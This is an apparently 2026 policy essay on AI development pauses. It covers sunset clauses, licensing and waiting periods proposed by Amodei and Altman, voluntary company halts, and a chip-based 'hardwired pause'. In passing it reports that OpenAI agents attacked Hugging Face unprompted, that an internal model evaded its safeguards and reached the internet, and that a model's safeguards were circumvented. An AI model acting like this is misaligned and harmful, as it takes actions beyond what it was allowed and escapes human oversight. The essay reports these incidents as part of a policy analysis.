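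Sanders had proposed a different release condition in March. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress enacted a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This condition adds little legally, since Congress can end any statutory moratorium by passing a law, but it might matter a good deal politically. Companies that wanted to build would have a reason to lobby for AI safety legislation. However, people could argue for years about whether a given law was protective enough.

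### Half a century of a speed limit

American aviation has had a ban that, like the proposed one on superintelligence, was defined by what a machine can do. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Aircraft at that speed create a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the government had exposed Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

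The FAA responded to complaints about noise by banning civil supersonic flight over land, so an engineer who designed a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not have sold tickets for a full-speed flight across the country. The FAA could authorise test flights, and in January 2025 a small aircraft built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California without an audible boom on the ground.

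The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land had no expiry date. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider every two years, starting at the end of 2020, whether it could relax the ban. The ban was still in force after 52 years when President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it within 180 days and replace it with an interim noise standard.

Weak demand, as well as the ban, kept supersonic airliners rare. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, in January 1973, before the ban took effect. Concorde used a lot of fuel and was expensive to run, and no successor had appeared by the time its transatlantic flights ended in 2003. With so few potential customers, the FAA had little reason to spend years writing a noise standard. An AI law that banned dangerous behaviour instead of general ability would avoid the FAA's mistake, but only if regulators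 could measure the danger as reliably as engineers can measure noise.

### What sunset clauses do

A sunset clause would have forced someone to defend the supersonic ban or let it expire. Legislators add such clauses to emergency powers, taxes and experimental programmes, hoping the deadline will make their successors re-examine the evidence.

American states have tried automatic end dates on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and 35 other states followed within about five years. In 1982 the campaign group Common Cause looked at nearly 1,500 sunset reviews and found that legislators had closed about a fifth of the agencies, changed about a third and renewed fewer than half with little or no alteration. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards that few people missed. The political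 scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, often because the reviews did not seem worth the time and money.

Expiry dates have a worse record in security laws. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 with a six-month limit. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Nicola McGarrity and two colleagues studied Australian anti-terrorism laws in 2012 and concluded that sunset clauses had seldom led to a serious review.

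Some laws do expire. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in September 2004, ten years after it began, because its supporters could not win the vote needed to renew it, although most Americans told pollsters they wanted to keep it. But an activity can continue after the law authorizing it lapses. Section 702, a US surveillance power, expired on 12 June 2026 after repeated deadlocks, but intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

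Nobody can use these cases to estimate a renewal rate for an AI halt, because legislators tend to attach sunset clauses to laws they already disagree about, and a state licensing board has little in common with a frontier laboratory. But the yearly odds of renewal or repeal greatly affect how long a ban lasts. Suppose Congress bans large training runs for a year at a time and has a 90% chance of renewing the ban each year. If that chance never changes, the ban lasts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 years on average. A standing ban that Congress has a 2% chance of repealing each year lasts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years on average. After 20 years, the yearly ban has a 12% chance of still being in force, compared with 67% for the standing ban.

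The percentages are invented, and they account for the whole difference. If the halt were so popular that Congress renewed it with 98% probability, the yearly ban would also last 50 years on average. A sunset clause changes what happens when Congress does not act, but not how much support the halt has. Suppose that 52 of 100 senators want to keep a halt and 48 want to end it. Under the Senate's long-standing practice of letting 41 members block most bills, opponents could not pass a repeal and supporters could not pass a renewal, so a standing ban would survive but a ban with a sunset clause would lapse.

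That advantage disappears when the renewal is part of a bill that has to pass, like the rider against heritable genome editing, which Congress has renewed for ten fiscal years in a row. That record is consistent with a 90% chance of renewal each time, which would produce ten in a row 35% of the time, or a 98% chance, which would do so 82% of the time. A sunset clause on an AI halt would therefore do more if the law required a separate vote on renewal, although a later Congress could drop that requirement.

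### A date, a condition or both

The usual objection to a fixed date is that it may arrive before anyone understands the danger. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended that September, almost three years before the hacking by AI agents that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited in support of his bill. A company that knows when a halt will end can also wait, buying chips and preparing its next model, without doing any extra safety work.

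A release condition may never be met, and governments may keep a halt in place even after scientists have done the work the condition requires. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider allowing some hunting again. Its scientists developed a cautious method of setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to permit a commercial hunt. Lifting the ban takes a three-quarters majority, and many governments had come to oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there were. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

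The whaling moratorium is probably the clearest example of the takeover Barnett feared. It also shows that a review date may not be enough to end a ban. The commission carried out much of the scientific work it had promised, but the rule had no provision for the ban to lapse if members could not agree on what to do next.

Antarctica's ban on mining combines a date with a condition. The countries that govern the continent agreed to the ban in 1991, and until 2048 they can change it only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference at which a large majority would be enough to change it, but the ban stays until binding rules on mining are in force. This protects the ban from early pressure to lift it and makes it somewhat easier to reopen later, though those who want to mine must still win support for a change.

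An AI law could make the state justify prolonging a halt. It might halt large training runs for two years and let the regulator extend the halt one year at a time, but only if it published a finding that named a specific danger and the evidence that would show the danger was gone. Courts could strike down unsupported findings. The regulator could not prolong the halt by doing nothing, which is how the European Commission held up maize 1507.

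Supporters of a pause have good reason to distrust an arrangement that puts the burden of proof on the state, because officials cannot easily prove that a model nobody has built would be dangerous. Developers cannot easily prove that it would be safe either, so whichever side has the burden loses when the evidence is missing. However carefully lawmakers draft the rule, they have to choose between the risk of lifting a pause too early and the risk of keeping it too long. One compromise would require developers to show safety during the first few years and the state to justify each extension after that.

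Regulators could also reopen the field in stages by raising a compute limit as safety methods are shown to work on smaller models. The Sanders–Casar bill would let a secretary raise or lower the limit each year. A fixed limit loosens over time because researchers find ways to do more with the same computation. In 2024, researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four years from now could produce a model that would take 64 times as much compute today. A halt would probably slow this research, and the MIRI treaty would forbid much of it. But a regulator that wanted to keep capability constant would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the ban.

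Exemptions can make a long halt more bearable and help end it. The Montreal Protocol, which PauseAI lists among its precedents, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but let countries keep using some of them in asthma inhalers until manufacturers had replacements. For AI, as for recombinant DNA, the most useful exemption would be for safety research. The Sanders–Casar pause on modifying large models could prevent some safety fixes if officials applied it strictly, although the bill also requires the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

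### Who could give the green light

Pause advocates commonly answer the fear of a permanent freeze by arguing that governments can restart AI development if they stop it unnecessarily, but that people who lose control of a superintelligence may never regain it. PauseAI worries about a halt that ends too soon, partly because companies may capture their regulators.

A halt could be legally reversed, since legislators can repeal a statute and governments can leave a treaty. MIRI's draft would keep existing AI applications in use and most chips intact under inspection, but it would stop much of the research that keeps specialists' skills current. Developers might then struggle to restart for lack of experienced people, as happened with American reactors.

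Reversing a halt also takes an institution that can approve the next step. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which only stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers continue once they have made a system safe enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", so that governments can restrain AI if they get better evidence that they need to. He accepts that people alive today would miss some of the benefits of safe superintelligence if it were delayed.

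Carlsmith mainly fears that international restraint could concentrate power and help authoritarian states gain ground. He also worries that a badly run halt could produce a backlash, and that an overhang could hit a society that has had no time to adapt. He thinks a halt might be too short because governments can track chips much more easily than they can track new algorithms, so any computing power that escapes the halt becomes more useful every year.

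Carlsmith's distinction nevertheless helps explain how a halt could last too long. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how a company trains its models. An international body would have to examine a new model closely before approving it, and Carlsmith expects this to be hard without sharing algorithms and other secrets among rival countries. Governments might therefore agree to a halt before they have settled how to approve new models.

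Carlsmith warns that this postponed problem could quickly become urgent if some AI development continued despite the halt. If the halt held, though, governments that felt safe from their rivals would have little reason to finish a difficult negotiation over how to restart, and the halt could continue because nobody had the authority to end it.

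## Licensing and waiting periods for frontier AI

Unlike a simple ban, a licensing regime would give an agency the authority to let developers continue. But if the agency refused them licenses or took too long to decide, the regime could become the de facto ban that Barnett feared.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such an agency to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. It would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI instead. A month later Andreessen wrote that some executives wanted regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Others objected that approvals would take too long. Congress never created the agency, and in May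 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing their models.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, revived the idea in 2026. In June he called for mandatory tests of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down.

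Amodei gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He thought this had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

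His second essay appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. (If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop.) He proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier with five parts:

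1. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.

2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block a release or a training run if it found the risk unacceptable.

3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors do.

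4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build later ones. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially".

5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

In *AI*, an instalment of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) observes that the power to block training and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. He considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that received the least attention.

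### How each power could produce a freeze

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators do not by themselves stop a company from training a model. An agency could demand a longer assessment each year, as nuclear regulators added guides in the 1970s, but the company could keep working unless the law required the agency to accept the assessment before training. The blogger Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that companies could satisfy the requirement with reports that reveal little.

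Evaluators could make a freeze less likely. An agency may refuse to approve a model because it knows too little about it, and evaluators who watched the company train the model could tell the agency what the tests had missed. This depends on companies giving evaluators enough access. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not yet provided full access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

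The government bears the burden of proof if it must find an unacceptable risk before it can block a model. The thresholds move that burden to the developer. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary of the plan, the agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. Barnett's argument about proof would then apply to every model above the threshold.

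Amodei's essay leaves the agency to decide what it will require for a model to pass the thresholds. That decision matters most for whether licensing becomes a freeze, because it determines how hard the thresholds are to pass. The agency can check security fairly directly. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei wants auditors to stage cyberattacks to see whether they can steal a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to copy it. Alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended, is much harder to test, as Barnett argued. An agency that demanded proof of alignment could keep the most capable models illegal indefinitely, while one that accepted good security and close monitoring could approve them.

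Amodei suggests giving this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute. The Center could tighten its thresholds without a new vote in Congress, but it could also loosen them, as the NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA. Developers could at least work toward meeting the thresholds. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

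Depending on how it defines a frontier model, a licensing law could cover more companies over time. Hot Air reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated sample legislation covering models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The critic puts today's leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as much, and notes that California and New York set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. Amodei says he wants to regulate only companies at the frontier, but a threshold fixed at 10<sup>25</sup> would cover smaller companies as computing became cheaper, so the agency would have to raise it regularly.

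### A wait that an agency could extend

The waiting period, at least in its original form, is the power least likely to cause a freeze, because it ends after a set number of days without anyone having to prove anything or sign an approval. During that time, the company can still sell the new model and, under narrow exceptions written into the law, use it for safety research.

But Amodei wants the agency to be able to extend the wait substantially. Neither Hot Air nor UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) mentions an upper limit on extensions. Without one, the agency could extend the wait from 90 days to two years, and then extend it again. Congress could prevent this by setting a maximum.

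Even a long waiting period would slow progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a mathematical model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers could continue with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

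In their model, the delay was about 2.6 times as long as the wait when the wait was 14 days, and 2.1 times as long when it was 60 days. If the lower ratio held for much longer periods, an agency would have to impose a wait of nearly five years to delay superintelligence by the ten years in Barnett's definition. This extrapolates far beyond two results from a speculative model, but it suggests that officials would need to extend the wait many times over before it became a freeze. They could impose a freeze much faster by refusing to let companies train new models.

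Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. Under existing American law, a company can ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary decision or to order a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed. These remedies may not help much, because judges are usually reluctant to overrule an agency on technical questions and a case can easily take longer than a model stays competitive. Pioneer won its case against the European Commission over maize 1507 and still got no licence. Developers would be better protected if they could proceed after a set period unless the agency objected, as under the FDA's 30-day rule for trials of new treatments.

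The US government can already block models without a licensing law. Masnick (2026) wrote on Techdirt that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after someone found a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew both within days of releasing them. Anthropic released newer versions of both on 9 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the episode did not lead to a freeze. But it is a reason to want a defined process, which could restrain officials more than their current powers do.

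### Whether an official would ever say yes

As Andreessen's argument implies, an official who approves a model that later causes a disaster can expect to lose their job, while people harmed by a refusal rarely know it. The best evidence of how this imbalance affects an agency comes from drug regulation.

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress passed a law that year requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it. The law was not the only cause, since drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller.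 In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising it for approving one were too frequent to count.

Congress and patients later corrected some of this imbalance. In 1988 AIDS activists, who knew how delays were harming them, surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, so officials still grant approvals even when they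 have more to fear from approving a drug than from delaying it.

An AI agency would hear more complaints about delay than the FDA did in 1974, because a company refused a license would know what it had lost and could afford many lobbyists. But the FDA can rely on clinical trials, which measure a drug's benefits and harms in a limited number of volunteers. Without a comparable test for AI, officials would find it harder to defend an approval, and their safest course would be to ask for more evidence.

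Caution could also be the right policy. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. They arrived at about 28% for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients, compared with the usual 2.5%. For some less deadly diseases, they recommended a standard stricter than 2.5%. By similar reasoning, an agency should be very slow to approve a model that might kill millions of people and quicker to approve one whose worst failure would be a costly hack.

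Amodei takes his model of supervision from banking, which has had something like a freeze on new companies. The economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich counted seven new American banks from 2009 to 2013, compared with more than 100 a year from 1990 to 2008. They estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. As with nuclear power, regulators were easy to blame for a decline that had several causes. Existing banks also kept operating, whereas an AI agency that refused every new model would stop the established companies too.

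### Critics on both sides

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, calls this kind of regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He said the FDA takes years to approve a product and predicted that China would win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Companies spend most of those years on trials before they apply, and the FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. Even ten months would be a serious delay for an AI company, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei.

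Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules to keep out competitors. Hot Air adds that the few outside experts able to evaluate frontier models belong to a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. His argument is more convincing about how a law would begin than about how officials would apply it ten years later, when fewer people would be watching.

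Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains about regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Companies that had captured the regulator would keep out new competitors, but they would be unlikely to let it freeze the technology because they would want their own models approved. A permanent freeze is more likely under officials whom the companies cannot influence.

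Other critics think Amodei has asked for too little. Eli Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused any deal, they would want research to resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, also found Amodei's plan insufficient.

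Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would constrain developers. He also asked Amodei whether he would want a pause that every country joined. Amodei tells critics who fear China that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports him, arguing that a US slowdown would also deprive Chinese developers of new American models to learn from.

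### What companies did in 2026

Several companies have already halted work voluntarily, mostly for short periods. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It announced this two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

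OpenAI halted work again in September after an internal model evaded its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* This time it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of November it was unclear whether that pause was still in force, the Turkish site Webtekno noted in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. But Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI has evidently resumed at least some work.

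Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and its head of research products, Dianne Penn, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". But in November the company announced restrictions on its own training. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei said the company might lengthen this wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

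Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work, not to an incident. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

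Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. That makes a company pause easy to end. The company that stops work pays for the delay, and its investors and customers can see rivals moving ahead. Anthropic said in its prospectus that a continuous series of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. Bostrom expected these pressures to end such pauses.

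A legally required halt would also apply to American rivals, so none of them could end it by catching up. The officials in charge would lose no sales while they waited. But every frontier company would have the same reason to lobby against the halt, whereas in a voluntary pause each company gains from the others' delays. The pauses of 2026 show that a company can interrupt a training run and return to it within weeks without losing the people who know how to do the work, but not what would happen after ten years.

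### OpenAI's moving limit

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement titled "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people and requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman said the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures improve and people's own abilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

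OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, and the measure doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged both problems. For the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

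OpenAI's limit could last longer than Amodei's thresholds because lifting it would require people to understand advanced systems better, as well as solve alignment. Amodei would let a model through once its safeguards matched its abilities, but Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As it stands, their limit could not freeze development because they propose no regulator, waiting period or penalty, so any company could ignore it.

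### The next Congress

Congress is more likely to pass a safety law after the Democratic victories in November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing broad AI legislation for the session starting in January 2027 and that some senators want a special committee on AI. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, because the Democrats lack the votes to override a veto, and in September he dismissed the call to pace frontier AI development. Supporters could instead attach a more limited safety measure to a bill that Congress has to pass. Lawmakers are already trying to add chip export controls, which Amodei supports, to this year's defence bill.

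If Amodei's plan became law, federal approval might not be enough. He wants federal rules to be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A model that passed the federal thresholds could still fail those of California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. If Congress later decided that the danger had passed and repealed its law, California's restrictions would remain in force until the state changed them or Congress overrode them.

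## A ten-year pause built into AI chips

Amodei's and Altman's plans would leave AI companies with the machines they need to train larger models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would gradually take those machines away. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that he had in mind a "temporary but durable" stop to frontier training, lasting "maybe 10 years".

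Cheating on such a pause would be hard because almost nobody would have the right chips. For the same reason, governments that wanted to end it could not do so quickly.

### What an inference-only chip leaves out

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, or weights. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, the steps must happen in order, and every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step begins. Training a very large model therefore requires tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged and takes far fewer chips.

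Today's leading AI chips can both train AI models and run them. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in the rest. Holliday said designers could also make it run only models approved as meeting safety standards. Even with a great many of these chips, neither people nor AI systems could efficiently train a new frontier model. The chips would therefore also block recursive self-improvement in which AI systems train their successors.

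Taalas, a Toronto company that the chip maker AMD has agreed to buy, already makes an extreme version of such a chip, with the weights of a single model permanently built in. Its first product, the HC1, contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published an independent test. Owners can still load small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, so regulators would have to decide which adjustments to allow.

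Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many companies want hardware tied to one model, since they would have to replace it whenever they changed models. A pause would remove much of this drawback, because no new frontier models would come out to make the old ones obsolete.

### Replacing the old chips

The economist Barry Eichengreen and two of his co-authors, Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, described the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English. Under the plan, countries would first stop producing chips that can train AI. Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, countries would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

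Until then, the old chips could keep running existing models, but governments would have to find and register nearly all of them and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this would probably take some time to become reliable. MIRI's draft treaty relies on similar checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that these work only on chips that inspectors know about, so they cannot rule out that researchers in a secret data centre are inventing and using better training methods.

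Some training could continue in the proposed "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared work that others could examine. A preserve could help end the pause if it produced evidence about how to control advanced models, much as the sealed laboratory did for recombinant DNA. But the better equipped it was for studying frontier models, the more useful its chips would be to anyone who wanted to build one.

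A preserve that ran for ten years would also need replacement chips. Governments could store some of the old ones or keep a small production line open under supervision. The line would make cheating a little easier, but it would also maintain some of the skills needed for a restart.

### How much hardware a cheat would need

The plan depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Other materials, such as refined rare earths and high-purity quartz, come from only a few places. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the same bottleneck, adds that officials can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one.

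China has tried to build the whole chip supply chain at home. Fithian said China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

They would also have to find the chips that already exist. Fithian expects this to be fairly easy because businesses record such expensive equipment and report it to the tax authorities to claim deductions. David Krueger, another co-author, teaches at the University of Montreal and runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI. He wrote in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

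A missing chip or two would hardly matter. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. In Mint, he and his two co-authors say that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheater would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else for all that time.

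A rough calculation suggests that the register would have to be nearly complete. David Feith, in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. If officials lost track of 0.1% of that output, the roughly 7,000 missing chips would need about six years, with today's methods, to do the work that 100,000 similar chips do in five months. But if officials lost track of 1.5%, the missing chips would be roughly as many as OpenAI used for Astra. The existing stock also includes chips from earlier years, so the acceptable percentage of missing chips would be even lower.

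By the same estimate, Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026. That is only 1–2% of American output, but the same order of magnitude as the number of chips used for Astra. If China stayed out and devoted a year or two of Huawei's production to training, it might match today's best models but would struggle to get far beyond them.

The authors studied only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. Holliday thought the United States could pause alone for a while to encourage China to join, but not for the full ten years. Either country might defect, but the three authors argue that the two would be dealing with each other repeatedly, so a government that broke the agreement might gain at first and then lose more when the other side responded. They concede that policymakers in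 both countries may lack the patience this requires.

### What limits the pause to about a decade

Eichengreen and his co-authors say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. As methods improve, cheating takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide. The ten years are therefore an estimate of how long the pause could hold, not an end date. If it held for longer and nobody had set an end date, it would meet Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause.

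Other pauses might break down much sooner because hardware would keep accumulating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries that can each try to advance in secret. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. A hardwired pause would slow this loss of response time by stopping the supply of new training-capable chips. Gan's example differs too much from the Berkeley plan to justify subtracting one figure from the other, but it shows why the chip ban matters so much to the plan's estimate.

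Training and inference also overlap. Reinforcement learning, for example, includes inference whenever the model attempts a task. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, an article about a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, argues that inference has become central to training and fine-tuning. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that more inference capacity would let more AI agents work in parallel on improving training methods.

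Both articles concern export controls, and neither shows that a country could train a frontier model on inference-only chips. ChinaTalk notes that the agents would also need training chips to run their experiments. But widespread access to fast, cheap inference chips could still lead to better algorithms, which anyone violating the pause could then use on a small number of hidden training chips. Users might also get more out of an existing model by letting it work on a problem for longer.

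Inspectors could look for forbidden research by scanning what people ask models to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant chip clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips. So if governments wanted a hardwired pause to slow research into training methods, they would need some surveillance of how people use AI as well as control of the factories.

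The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a broader criticism. It doubts that regulators can verify what frontier systems can do, and argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. The hardwired pause largely avoids the first problem, since inspectors would count chips and check what they were doing without measuring a model's abilities. It doesn't avoid the second, because people would still know how to train models, and the proposal's condition about efficiency assumes that they would get better at it.

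### What countries would lose

The authors expect countries to keep the economic benefits of existing models, and Krueger says a hardwired pause is possible without "tanking the U.S. economy". This is plausible for people who already use AI, because chips designed for a fixed model could make it faster and cheaper to run, and businesses might spend years finding new uses for it.

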